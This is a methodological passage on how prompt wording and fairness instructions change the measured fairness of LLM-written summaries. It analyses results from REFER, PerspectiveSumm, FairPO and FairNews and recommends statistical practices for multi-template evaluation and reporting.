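Besides naming the topic or source, researchers have added sentences telling the model to be fair, act as an unbiased person, count the opinions first, or use three sentences. These are all instruction variants, so a change in the score isn't by itself evidence that the score is unreliable. General requests for fairness have had little effect on summaries of reviews. More specific instructions have had moderate effects, sometimes reducing measured fairness.

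### General requests for fairness

In the REFER experiments, Huang and colleagues compared five pairs of prompts. The second prompt in each pair adds a step in which the model counts the opinions. The first prompts are:

- the basic PerspectiveSumm request;
- "be fair with your output", followed by the basic request;
- "You are an unbiased person", followed by the basic request;
- "Let's think step by step", followed by the basic request;
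- a team of agents, with separate prompts for writing the summary, counting the opinions, checking one against the other and revising the text.

The second and third prompts ask for fairness in general terms, without any counting. On product reviews, "be fair with your output" lowered GPT-3.5's BUR by about one point but raised Llama-3-8B's by 2.1 points, making Llama-3-8B's summaries less fair. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, the change was at most 0.15 points. The "unbiased person" role changed every model's BUR by less than 0.8 points.

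These models may already have been trying to write fair summaries. The word "fair" in the request is also ambiguous, and a model that responded by giving both sides equal space would score poorly on BUR whenever the inputs were skewed.

### Counting the opinions first

REFER stands for "frequency framed prompting". It draws on psychology experiments in which people reasoned more accurately about counts, such as 3 in 10, than about abstract probabilities. The added text is an instruction to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, and then to write "a balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions".

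This addition includes the group names and requests for a count and a proportional summary. Huang and colleagues present counting as an alternative to an abstract request for balance, but their prompt includes both. To isolate the effect of counting, they would need a third version with the same request for a proportional summary but no request for a count.

The paper's main results table is also easy to misread, because its caption describes plus signs as improvements. Lower scores are fairer, and separate tables for each input mix show that minus signs mark the improvements. For example, the main table gives a change of −4.07 in GPT-3.5's SPD on reviews when the counting step is combined with "Let's think step by step". In the separate tables, its SPD falls for all three mixes, from 0.35 to 0.30, 0.16 to 0.13 and 0.54 to 0.51.

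For the basic request and the team of agents, the tables contradict each other. According to the main table, counting increased GPT-3.5's SPD on reviews by 0.84 points in the agent version, but the separate tables show a decrease for every mix. The other three pairs are more consistent. The table below shows how adding the counting step to each of them changes BUR on reviews. Negative numbers are improvements.

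| Model | Added to "be fair" | Added to "unbiased person" | Added to "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.37 | −1.89 | −3.71 |
| GPT-4o | −1.11 | −0.60 | −2.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | −1.37 | −0.08 | +0.59 |
| Llama-3-70B | −1.49 | −3.67 | −2.56 |

Fourteen of the 15 changes are improvements, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the changes are small, and the largest amounts to about 33 summaries in 900.

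The SPD results are less consistent. Llama-3-8B became less fair in all three pairs, on both reviews and political tweets. GPT-3.5 improved on reviews but got worse on tweets. Llama-3-70B improved by 3.4 to 5.3 points on tweets and hardly changed on reviews.

Huang and colleagues conclude that counting helps larger models more because they are better at following complex instructions. The sample output in which Llama-3-8B skipped the count fits this explanation but is only one example. The sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini aren't public, so the evidence on size comes mainly from comparing two Llama models.

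Even where counting helped, the summaries stayed far from the input proportions. When three quarters of the reviews were on one side, the counting step lowered SOF from 0.12 to 0.11 for every model except Llama-3-8B. With two groups, SOF is half the shortfall of the underrepresented group, which here is the majority. The majority's estimated share therefore rose from about 51% to 53%, while ratio fairness requires 75%.

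The classifier used to compute SPD gives a similar result for GPT-3.5. On mostly negative reviews, SPD fell from 0.54 to 0.51, which means the negative share of the summary rose from roughly 21% to 24%.

### Telling the model the proportions

A prompt can also supply the counts, so the model doesn't have to work them out. This version gave the best SOF and SPD results in the REFER experiments, though part of the SPD gain may come from summaries that repeat the counts. Users rarely know the true counts, and Huang and colleagues treat this version as an upper limit on what prompting can achieve.

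The PerspectiveSumm study includes a similar test. Zhang and colleagues describe it as adding a definition of fairness, but the prompt they print is more specific. It gives the percentages of reviews by men and by women, with an instruction that the men's reviews take up the same percentage of the summary's length. It doesn't label the individual tweets, so the model has to infer whether a man or a woman wrote each one.

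The table shows GPT-3.5's scores without and with the instruction, using single-word matching.

| Dataset | BUR | UER | SOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 51.11 → 47.48 | 7.53 → 7.18 | 0.17 → 0.98 |
| Election tweets | 72.67 → 67.04 | 5.00 → 4.35 | 0.54 → 1.03 |
| Yelp reviews | 21.80 → 21.73 | 3.01 → 2.98 | 1.25 → 1.27 |

On BUR, this is a net improvement of 49 out of 1,350 summaries for Claritin, 76 out of 1,350 for the election and one out of 1,500 for Yelp. The effect on election tweets looks real, but there is none for Yelp.

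SOF got worse on all three datasets. It probably compares the groups' average shortfalls. If so, we estimate that the two genders' shortfalls on Claritin were about 7.4 and 7.7 points without the instruction and about 6.2 and 8.2 with it. One gender's shortfall therefore shrank by at least a point, while the other's grew by about half a point or more. BUR and UER both improved, so a researcher who reported only those two scores would have missed this.

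The same instruction had mixed effects on Llama-2-13B. Its BUR improved from 47.04 to 45.26 on Claritin but worsened from 21.80 to 23.13 on Yelp and by the eight points described earlier on election tweets.

Zhang and colleagues also had people rate 20 of GPT-3.5's Claritin summaries under each prompt. The instruction left readability and the number of factual errors almost unchanged, but coherence fell from 4.30 to 3.80 out of 5. A length quota for each gender may make a summary more disjointed.

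### An instruction against fine-tuning

Li and colleagues used the PerspectiveSumm prompting method as a baseline for FairPO, their method of fine-tuning models to write fairer summaries. They say the prompt is based on the distribution of groups in the input, but they don't give its wording.

FairPO trains a model to prefer the fairer of two summaries of the same texts. It creates pairs that differ in balance by removing a few texts from the most overrepresented or most underrepresented group and having the model summarise the rest. Training also gives more weight to summaries that would correct a bias across the whole dataset.

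The team tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on Amazon reviews and two sets of political tweets. The table gives average scores over the three datasets, and lower scores mean fairer summaries.

| Score | Model | Basic prompt | Fairness prompt | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Coverage | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.53 |
| | Mistral-7B | 5.12 | 4.68 | 4.04 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 5.11 | 4.78 | 4.15 |
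| Coverage Parity | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| | Mistral-7B | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The prompt alone achieved between a third and just over half of FairPO's improvement in Equal Coverage, and about 60 to 80% of its improvement in Coverage Parity. The prompt produced an overall gain for every model in each of three random splits of the data, which makes this finding more convincing than most in this area.

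There were exceptions on individual datasets. For Llama on SemEval, a set of tweets for and against particular targets, Coverage Parity was 0.29 with the prompt and 0.66 with FairPO. For Gemma on MITweet, the other tweet dataset, the prompt made Equal Coverage slightly worse in all three splits.

The prompt also seems to have made the summaries worse. Li and colleagues had Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, compare each summary with one from the original model and prompt. For Gemma, the fairness prompt's win rate was 43 percentage points below its loss rate on fluency, and 51 points below on both relevance and factuality. The gaps were 15 to 24 points for Llama and at most 6 for Mistral. FairPO's summaries won more often than they lost on all three qualities.

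This loss of quality matters for the fairness result because a worse summary can get a better Equal Coverage score. Suppose four buyers praise a kettle's speed, four complain of a leak, and the summary is "It boils quickly". Coverage is 1 for the positive group and 0 for the negative group, so Equal Coverage is 0.5. Now suppose the model adds "This summary reflects both groups fairly". No review implies that sentence, so coverage for the positive group falls to 0.5 and Equal Coverage improves to 0.25, although the summary still omits the leak.

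Llama-2-13B added sentences like this in the PerspectiveSumm study. We don't know whether Gemma did the same here, but its quality scores are a reason to check. FairPO's improvement is less open to this objection because its summaries didn't get worse.

### Four fairness prompts for news

Huang and colleagues tried several kinds of instruction on FairNews. They built this dataset from *All the News 2.0*, a public collection of articles from 27 American publications. They grouped articles with similar text that appeared within a few days of each other into 181 events, with three to nine articles per event and 742 in total. The left, centre and right labels come from AllSides, which rates the political bias of news outlets. Because the labels apply to publishers, an individual article may lean differently. Events with many articles tend to have more from the left.

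The five fairness scores work as follows:

- *Neutralisation* is the share of sentences with a neutral tone.
- *Equal Fairness* is the gap between the most and least common political leanings among the summary's sentences.
- *Ratio Fairness* is the distance between the mix of publishers in the input and a classifier's confidence that the whole summary is left, centre or right.
- *Entity Coverage* is the share of people, organisations and other named entities in the articles that the summary mentions.
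- *Entity Sentiment Similarity* compares the sentiment towards the two most frequent entities in the articles and in the summary.

Higher values are better for Neutralisation and Entity Coverage, and lower values for the other three.

The political scores depend heavily on the classifier. When the input had equal numbers of articles from each side, only 4 to 22% of the average summary counted as centrist. By this measure, Gemma-3-27B's summaries were 66% right-leaning and those of the smallest Qwen model were 54% left-leaning. The summaries may underrepresent centrist reporting, or the classifier may rarely assign the centre label. Ratio Fairness also treats the classifier's confidence as a share of the text, so an evenly mixed summary looks very one-sided if the classifier labels it right-leaning with 95% confidence.

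The baseline prompt gives the model the role of a summarisation assistant and asks for a comprehensive summary. The table compares this prompt with the four fairness prompts.

| Prompt | Approximate length of new text | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 9 words | none |
| Instruction | 30 words | asks the model to separate facts from opinions; mentions one "article" instead of several |
| Structured | 100 words | drops the assistant role; warns about publishers' leanings; asks for alternative views and wider context |
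| Reference | 100 words, plus the publisher and leaning of each article | drops the assistant role; asks for a "concise" summary; asks the model to keep each publisher's tone |

Only the persona prompt is close to a minimal edit. It describes the assistant as "unbiased" and adds that the assistant doesn't favour any viewpoint. A change in score under the reference prompt has several possible causes, including the shorter length. Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check that all the prompts kept the original task, but that check evidently allowed the change from "comprehensive" to "concise".

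The team tested these prompts on a medium-sized model from each family, because medium-sized models had performed best overall with the baseline. The results appear as charts, so the direction of each change is easier to report than its exact size. Most summaries became more neutral in tone, with the largest shift under the reference prompt and the smallest under the structured one. Ratio Fairness generally improved with the instruction and persona prompts, while results for Equal Fairness were mixed. Huang and colleagues recommend the structured prompt when in doubt because its effects varied least between models.

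Entity Coverage fell below the baseline in all three model families. The fall was apparently small, but the baseline was only about 8 to 10%. At that rate, if the articles name 40 people and organisations, a typical summary mentions three or four, so losing one is noticeable. The team suggests that fairness instructions narrow what a summary covers. Shorter summaries could also lower coverage, at least with the reference prompt, but the paper appears to report summary lengths only for the baseline.

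Entity Sentiment Similarity hardly changed under any prompt. Huang and colleagues suspect that models encode sentiment towards entities too deeply for a prompt to affect it. But the instructions in the prompts may also conflict. The reference prompt tells the model to use a neutral tone and to preserve the original sentiment, and a model can't fully do both when the sources are hostile. Suppose half the sentences about a senator in the source articles are negative and half are neutral. A summary with only neutral sentences gets the best possible score for tone but differs from the sources in entity sentiment.

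The paper also reports that the reference prompt lowered summary quality the most, but the ROUGE scores behind this claim are hard to interpret. ROUGE-1 was about 0.038 lower than with the baseline prompt for all nine Llama and Qwen models, regardless of their size or original score. The drop would normally vary more across separate sets of summaries, and the paper doesn't explain why it was so uniform.

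### Asking for a length

In the PerspectiveSumm length test described earlier, GPT-3.5's summaries were fairest with three sentences and least fair with one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a medium length works best because balance is harder to achieve in very short or very long summaries.

Part of this could be arithmetic. A model that picked points at random from a balanced input, with each point belonging to one of two groups, would have no bias. A four-point summary from it would be fair under BUR only if it had two points from each group, which would happen 37.5% of the time. With ten points, a split of four to six would also be acceptable, and about 66% of summaries would be fair. The model's BUR would therefore fall from 62.5 to about 34.

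This can explain why one sentence did worst, but not why five did worse than three. Human ratings suggest that the five-sentence summaries had other problems. Their average readability was 2.90 out of 5, compared with 4.60 for three sentences and 4.40 with no length request. These ratings come from only 20 summaries for each length. Three sentences also may not be the best choice for other models or datasets.

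A fairness instruction can also change a summary's length, even if it doesn't mention length. A model that has to count opinions, acknowledge bias and note alternative views will probably write more unless the prompt sets a word limit. Researchers testing such an instruction should set the same limit in the prompts with and without the instruction, and check that the summaries are similar in length.

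### Unstable scores or obedient models

These changes in fairness scores could mean that the scores depend on the prompt, that models can follow a request for fairness, or both. The two interpretations are relevant to different questions.

Anyone ranking models by their normal behaviour needs to know whether a harmless rewording would change the scores. Instruction variants can't show this, but they do show why fairness instructions shouldn't differ between the prompts in a comparison. With the basic prompt, GPT-4's BUR on the PerspectiveSumm election tweets was about seven points better than GPT-3.5's. Adding the fairness instruction brought GPT-3.5 within 1.3 points of GPT-4's basic-prompt score.

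The evidence that specific instructions make summaries fairer is moderately encouraging, with the most consistent results coming from Li and colleagues. The evidence for general requests such as "be fair" is weak. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow long instructions better.

A model that ignores instructions can look stable. If Llama-3-8B often leaves out a count that the prompt asks for, adding that instruction may hardly change its score, but the score could still change if the basic request were reworded.

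Adding a placebo prompt, such as "be clear with your output" in place of "be fair with your output", would make these experiments easier to interpret. If both wordings change BUR by the same amount, the request for fairness probably isn't the cause.

The other is a prompt with false counts. A researcher could give a model six positive and two negative reviews but tell it that two are positive and six are negative. If the summary becomes mostly negative, the model is following the stated counts rather than the reviews. Its better score with true counts would then be weak evidence that it can judge the balance of opinions itself.

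## Comparing several wordings and reporting the result

The studies described so far mostly use one basic request, sometimes with extra instructions. To find out whether a fairness ranking would survive rewording, researchers need to compare several versions of the same request. This takes seven steps:

1. Decide exactly which claim to test.
2. Write variants of the template that each change one feature.
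3. Check that the variants ask for the same thing.
4. Run every model on the same inputs with every variant.
5. Repeat some runs without changing anything, to measure the noise floor.
6. Work out how much of the variation comes from the models, the templates and chance.
7. Report the results for every variant, including the inconvenient ones.

### Deciding what to claim

The claim "Model A writes fairer summaries than model B" is about the models in general, so it should hold for any wording that people might reasonably use. "The summaries on this shopping site are fair" is about the site's own template, so testing other templates adds little. "Users get fair summaries however they ask" requires even the worst wording to produce fair summaries, so a single bad result can refute it.

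Researchers should also choose the fairness score and the smallest difference that matters before they see any results. Five templates and the four PerspectiveSumm scores allow 20 comparisons between two models. If the models are about equally fair, each will probably score better in some of these, and someone who picks the comparison afterwards can present either model as fairer.

### Writing and checking the variants

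Changing one feature of the prompt at a time shows which feature caused a difference in measured fairness. In the PerspectiveSumm template, for example, one variant could replace "Please write" with "Write", another could put the request before the reviews, and a third could shorten the closing cue to "Summary:".

A researcher could also write a template for each of the eight combinations of these three changes. Each change then appears in four of the eight templates, so every summary helps to estimate all three effects. The combinations can also show whether the effect of one change depends on another. For example, the closing cue might matter only when the request comes first, because several hundred words of reviews then separate the request from the point where the model starts its summary.

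A language model can write the variants, but some will be invalid. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, producing about 200 paraphrases per task, and then checked them by hand. About 90% were valid for one group of tasks and 84% for the other. Removing the invalid ones hardly changed the model rankings, so the team concluded that manual checks were unnecessary.

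That conclusion may not apply to a fairness test with five variants. A few bad paraphrases have little effect among 200, but one bad variant in five is 20% of the evidence. Mizrahi and colleagues also used tasks with clear criteria for success, such as finding a word that rhymes. Rewording a request for a summary can change its meaning more subtly, as when "salient information" becomes "a comprehensive summary".

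An automatic check followed by a human one seems safer. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used both in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, a study of language models that grade customer service calls. They edited call transcripts, for instance by changing the employee's name, and had Claude-4-Sonnet reject edits that altered the meaning. It rejected 20% of the edits relating to ethnicity and religion. People who checked the edited transcripts found that at least 98% in every category had kept their meaning.

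### Using the same inputs

Each model should summarise the same sets of reviews, in the same order and with the same settings, under every template. With four models, five templates, 300 sets and two runs, this requires 12,000 summaries.

Using the same inputs matters because some sets are much harder to summarise fairly than others. Suppose one template produces 513 unfair summaries out of 900 (57%) and another produces 486 (54%). If each template had its own 900 sets, the margin of error on the three-point difference would be about 4.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

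If both templates use the same 900 sets, we can use McNemar's test, which ignores every set that gets the same verdict under both. Suppose 54 sets get an unfair summary only under the original template and 27 only under the new one. The difference is still three points, but the margin of error is now about two, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mizrahi and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare OpenAI models' results under the original instructions and under the best paraphrases, and 26 of the 40 differences were significant.

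In the REFER experiments, Huang and colleagues tested every prompt on the same collections but compared the prompts with Mann-Whitney tests, which treat the two sets of scores as unrelated. These tests may have missed some real differences.

### Separating the sources of variation

The formula introduced earlier for a model's score needs two more terms, an overall mean and an error:

score = *μ* + *a*(*m*) + *b*(*t*) + *c*(*m*, *t*) + *e*

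Here *μ* is the average over all models and templates. The model effect *a*(*m*), the template effect *b*(*t*) and the model-by-template effect *c*(*m*, *t*) have the same meanings as before, but are now measured relative to *μ*. The error *e* is the variation between repeated runs of the same model with the same template. A ranking of models is supposed to reflect only *a*(*m*).

When all the models share a template, only the model-by-template effect and the error can distort the ranking. Running more inputs or repeating runs can reduce the error but not the model-by-template effect, because every run of model *m* with template *t* includes the same *c*(*m*, *t*). Only averaging over more templates reduces that effect's influence on the ranking.

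The procedure runs each model with each template more than once because a single run per combination wouldn't let us tell the model-by-template effect from error.

### An example with four models

As an example, the table gives the REFER results for product reviews. The scores are SPD, the average gap between the sentiment of the input and that of the summary, so lower scores mean fairer summaries. The last row gives each model's *prompt spread*, which is its highest score minus its lowest.

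| Prompt | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 26.87 | 27.97 | 28.43 | 30.77 |
| "Be fair" | 27.57 | 28.60 | 29.70 | 30.67 |
| "Unbiased person" | 28.53 | 26.80 | 28.50 | 30.53 |
| "Step by step" | 26.97 | 25.53 | 28.17 | 30.17 |
| Average | 27.49 | 27.23 | 28.70 | 30.54 |
| Prompt spread | 1.66 | 3.07 | 1.53 | 0.60 |

The last three prompts are instruction variants, so the table doesn't show how the models would respond to paraphrases. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

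With the basic request, only 1.56 points separate the top three models. Llama-3-8B's spread across the four prompts is about twice that, so its rank could easily depend on the prompt. It ranks second with two of them and first with the other two.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. Compared with the basic request:

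- "Be fair" keeps all six pairs in order, so tau is 1.
- "Step by step" reverses the two Llama models, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.
- "Unbiased person" puts Llama-3-70B behind both Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

Tau does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. With "unbiased person", GPT-4o is only 0.03 points ahead of Llama-3-70B. The scores in the table look like averages of three figures rounded to one decimal place, so rounding alone could explain that gap. If we treat the two models as tied, that pair counts as neither the same nor opposite, and tau rises from 0.33 to (4 − 1)/6, or 0.5.

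Tau also depends on which models the researcher includes. Adding a fifth model that came last with every prompt would raise the value of 0.67 to 0.8 and the value of 0.33 to 0.6, even though the order of the other four would be no more stable.

We can also divide the variation among the 16 scores into the parts described above. Differences between the models' averages account for 76% of it and differences between the prompts' averages for 11%. The other 13% is the model-by-template effect and error combined. Much of the 76% comes from GPT-4o-mini. Without that model, the shares are 36% for models, 34% for prompts and 30% for the rest. A benchmark with one or two very unfair models can therefore seem robust to wording even if wording changes the order of the leading models.

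The safest conclusion from this table is that GPT-4o-mini was the least fair of the four, since it ranked last with every prompt and was at least 0.97 points behind the next model. The order of the two Llama models is uncertain, because the larger one led by about a point with two of the prompts and the smaller one by about a point and a half with the other two.

Prompt spread also helps in judging an instruction meant to improve fairness. Huang and colleagues conclude that asking for a count of the opinions changes fairness more than switching between the other prompts does. Measured by SPD, this is true of GPT-4o-mini. Adding the request for a count to the last three prompts in the table improved its SPD by 3.2 to 4.3 points, compared with a prompt spread of 0.60. For Llama-3-70B, adding the request changed SPD by at most one point, which is less than its prompt spread of 1.66.

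### Measuring the noise floor

Huang and colleagues set the temperature close to zero, which should make repeated runs similar, but they don't report any repeated runs. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be noise.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues did measure the noise. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about 3,000 call transcripts, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer, and counted how often the answers changed when the transcripts were edited. They also ran the original transcripts several times with the same prompt and settings.

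Claude-4-Sonnet, the fairest model in the study, changed its answers in 5.41% of cases after an edit and in 1.33% of cases when given the same input again. The edits therefore probably caused most of the 5.41%. Without the repeated runs, a reader couldn't tell whether the 5.41% showed unfairness or ordinary inconsistency.

The comparison concerns grading, not summarising, and the researchers edited the transcripts instead of the prompt. Every model received the same prompt, so the study can't show whether its fairness ranking depends on the wording. But others could use repeated runs in the same way to test summarisation templates.

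Researchers should calculate the noise floor with the same statistic they report. For a prompt spread over four templates, the noise floor is the spread over four identical runs, which chance alone makes larger than zero. If the score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average spread over four runs is about 0.6 points, the same as GPT-4o-mini's prompt spread in the REFER results.

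Researchers can also test a change that should make no difference. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that match résumés to job advertisements. When they replaced the name on each résumé with one typical of another racial or gender group, many of the highest-ranked résumés dropped out of the top places. But replacing it with another name from the same group had a very similar effect, so much of what looked like discrimination may have been a general sensitivity to names. Replacing line breaks with spaces made one model drop 73% of its top five résumés.

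A test of templates could include a similar control, such as an extra space before the request. If the space changes the fairness score as much as a paraphrase does, the paraphrase's effect probably doesn't come from its wording.

### Correcting for many tests

Seshadri and colleagues also had six models summarise résumés. Their template had slots for the length (100 or 200 words) and the point of view (first or third person), and they ran the models at two temperatures. They generated each summary five times to allow for random variation.

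The researchers compared summaries of résumés that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's race or gender. They used five measures: ease of reading, reading time, positive or negative sentiment, subjectivity, and regard, which estimates how favourably a text presents a person. There were four comparisons between groups, such as Black women and white women. In total, this made

6 models × 5 measures × 4 comparisons × 2 temperatures × 2 lengths × 2 points of view = 960 tests.

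At the usual 5% level, about 48 of 960 tests would be significant even if race and gender had no effect at all. Two common methods correct for this.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. With 960 tests, a result would need a p-value below about 0.00005 to count as significant, so the correction misses many real effects.

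The *Benjamini-Hochberg correction* instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of *m* values with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. For example, five tests might give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.029, 0.035 and 0.20. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four results are significant. The Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.01, so only the first result would be significant.

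Seshadri and colleagues mainly used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, applying it separately to each model's 80 race tests and 80 gender tests. Changing the applicant's gender produced almost no significant differences. Changing race produced significant differences for five of the six models, and about 17% of the race tests were significant for Mixtral 8x7B.

Each summary covers one person's résumé, so these results don't show whether a summary represents several groups fairly. The researchers also combined the results for both lengths and both points of view, so we can't tell whether Mixtral's differences appeared in all four versions of the request or mainly in one. A study of prompt wording should report each version separately, which this design would have allowed.

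Another drawback of counting significant tests is that the count depends on the amount of data. With enough résumés, even a trivial difference becomes significant. In their matching experiment, Seshadri and colleagues combined job advertisements from the same occupation, and the average share of significant results rose from 3.66% to 30.68%. They attribute this rise mainly to the metric and not to a change in the models' behaviour. Researchers should therefore report the size of each difference as well as whether it is significant.

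### Mean, worst case or distribution

Researchers who score a model on several prompt templates have to decide how to combine the scores. Mizrahi and colleagues, who call this approach multi-prompt evaluation, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

For developers describing a new model, they recommend the average over all the paraphrases. For someone building a product with a fixed template, they recommend the model's best score, since that person can choose the template that suits the model. They also propose a combined score for products in which users write their own prompts:

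combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

A model with a best score of 0.80 and an average of 0.60 gets 0.64. A model with a best score of 0.75 and an average of 0.72 gets 0.73, because its performance depends less on the wording. These formulas assume that higher scores are better, so a researcher using them with BUR would first have to convert it to the share of fair summaries.

Which model ranks first can depend on whether a report uses the best, average or worst score across wordings. For one rhyming task, two models tied for the highest best score at 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. In the REFER table, Llama-3-8B has the best average and the best single score, but Llama-3-70B has a better worst score, though by only 0.07 points.

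For fairness, the worst case deserves more attention than it gets in Mizrahi and colleagues' proposals. A user who chooses a bad wording gets an unfair summary even if the average fairness score across all wordings is good. But the worst score tends to get worse as a researcher adds templates, and a single odd template can determine it.

Reporting the whole distribution avoids choosing one number. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest giving the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. With a score such as BUR, where lower is better, the 5th percentile represents the expert and the 95th the inexperienced user.

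Estimating a distribution normally requires a lot of computing. A hundred templates and 900 sets of reviews would take 90,000 summaries per model. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, runs only a small sample of the combinations, chosen so that every template and every test item appears about equally often. It then estimates the rest from a formula for the probability that a model succeeds on item *j* with template *i*:

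P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θᵢ* − *βⱼ*)))

Here *θᵢ* measures how good the template is and *βⱼ* how hard the item is. If a template does well on items that are hard for most templates, PromptEval infers that it would also do well on easier items it hasn't been tested on. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the method accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full. In the example with reviews, that would mean 1,800 summaries instead of 90,000.

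Polo and colleagues did not test the method on summary fairness. It should suit BUR, which labels each summary fair or unfair. It is less suitable for Coverage Parity, which is defined only for a whole collection of summaries. The formula also assumes that the same items are hard under every template. That assumption could fail if one wording encourages evenly split summaries, because skewed inputs would be hard under that wording but not necessarily under the others.

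Mizrahi and colleagues describe a simpler way to estimate just the average. They chose a random paraphrase of the prompt for each test item, scored the whole set, and repeated this 20 times. In a fairness comparison, every model should get the same random assignment of paraphrases to test items, so that the results stay paired.

### How many wordings are enough

The number of wordings needed depends on how large the gap between the models is and how much it varies from one wording to another. In the REFER table, GPT-4o is ahead of GPT-4o-mini by an average of 1.84 points. If we treat the four wordings as a random sample of possible wordings, the margin of error for that average is about 0.95 points, so four are enough to show that GPT-4o is fairer.

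For the two Llama models, the average gap is 0.26 points and the margin of error is 2.4. If the gap kept varying as much as it does across these four prompts, researchers would need about 40 prompts to reduce the margin to half a point, which would still be too wide to be confident about a lead of 0.26. They would do better to report that the two models are about equally fair.

These calculations are rough because Huang and colleagues chose prompts that gave different instructions rather than picking them at random. A study using close paraphrases would probably need fewer templates. Five to ten seems a reasonable start, provided that the researcher decides in advance when to add more, so that they don't keep adding templates until their preferred model leads.

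The number of templates also affects the prompt spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average spread is about 2 standard deviations with four templates, 3 with ten and 5 with a hundred. A spread of three points over four templates therefore suggests much greater sensitivity than the same spread over a hundred.

Results from other tasks suggest that one template is often not enough. Kendall's *W* measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It is 0.78 for the four REFER prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues found values between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder ones. For 15 of these 25 tasks, they found two valid paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. These pairs are extreme cases picked from around 200 paraphrases per task, so they don't show how much rankings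 usually differ.

Some of this instability may also come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines whether prompt sensitivity is a real weakness of models or a product of how researchers evaluate them. In Mizrahi and colleagues' study, replacing a full stop with a colon raised one model's accuracy from 4% to 65% on a task that asked for a word without a given letter. The model may have become better at avoiding the letter, or it may have given its answer in a form the scoring script could read. Summary fairness scores have similar weaknesses, so testing more templates can't make up for a flawed scoring method.

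### The case for one fixed template

There are good reasons to keep using a single template: it costs less and makes results easier to compare over time. If every team wrote its own paraphrases, these would become another difference between studies. Some paraphrases are also so awkward that nobody would use them, and a model shouldn't rank lower for doing badly on those.

A fixed template is also the most realistic test of a product that always uses the same one. The developers of a shopping site that summarises reviews with its own prompt don't need to know how the model would respond to another site's prompt.

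These arguments justify having a standard template but not drawing general conclusions from it. If a template suits one model, every study that uses it will favour that model, and agreement between the studies will make the result look more reliable than it is. The original template may also overstate the performance of models generally. In Mizrahi and colleagues' small test of OpenAI models, scores with the original instructions were higher than the estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

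A benchmark can keep one standard template and add a fixed, published set of paraphrases, which gives most of the advantages of both approaches. The standard template allows comparisons with older results, and the paraphrases show how much those results depend on its wording. Teams with small budgets could run the paraphrases only on the models whose scores are close.

If a team tries ten templates on the same reviews for each model and reports only the fairest result, some of the apparent improvement will be luck. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing the chosen template on new examples.

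### What to report

Many developers don't publish the templates they use in evaluations. Mizrahi and colleagues name the reports on GPT-4, PaLM, LLaMA and Gemini as examples. They accept that developers may have reasons for this, such as keeping test material out of training data, but withholding the templates prevents others from checking how much the wording matters.

A report on summary fairness should include:

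- the full text of every template, including delimiters, line breaks and any system message, with an explanation of how each variant differs from the original;
- how the researchers wrote the variants and checked their meaning, and how many they rejected;
- the exact model versions, temperature, length limit and number of runs;
- the number of input sets, the mix of groups in them, and whether every model and template used the same sets in the same order;
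- the fairness score, including the prompt for any model that splits or judges the summaries;
- each model's score with each template, as well as its average, worst case and prompt spread;
- the noise floor for each statistic;
- the differences between models with margins of error, the number of tests and any correction for multiple tests;
- the length and quality of the summaries under each template, since either can change the fairness score.

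The conclusion should also include the parts of the ranking that held with every wording. For the REFER example, an accurate statement would be: "GPT-4o-mini wrote the least fair review summaries of the four models with all four prompts. Llama-3-70B was fairer than Llama-3-8B with two prompts and less fair with the other two. We ran each prompt once, so we don't know how much of this difference is due to chance."
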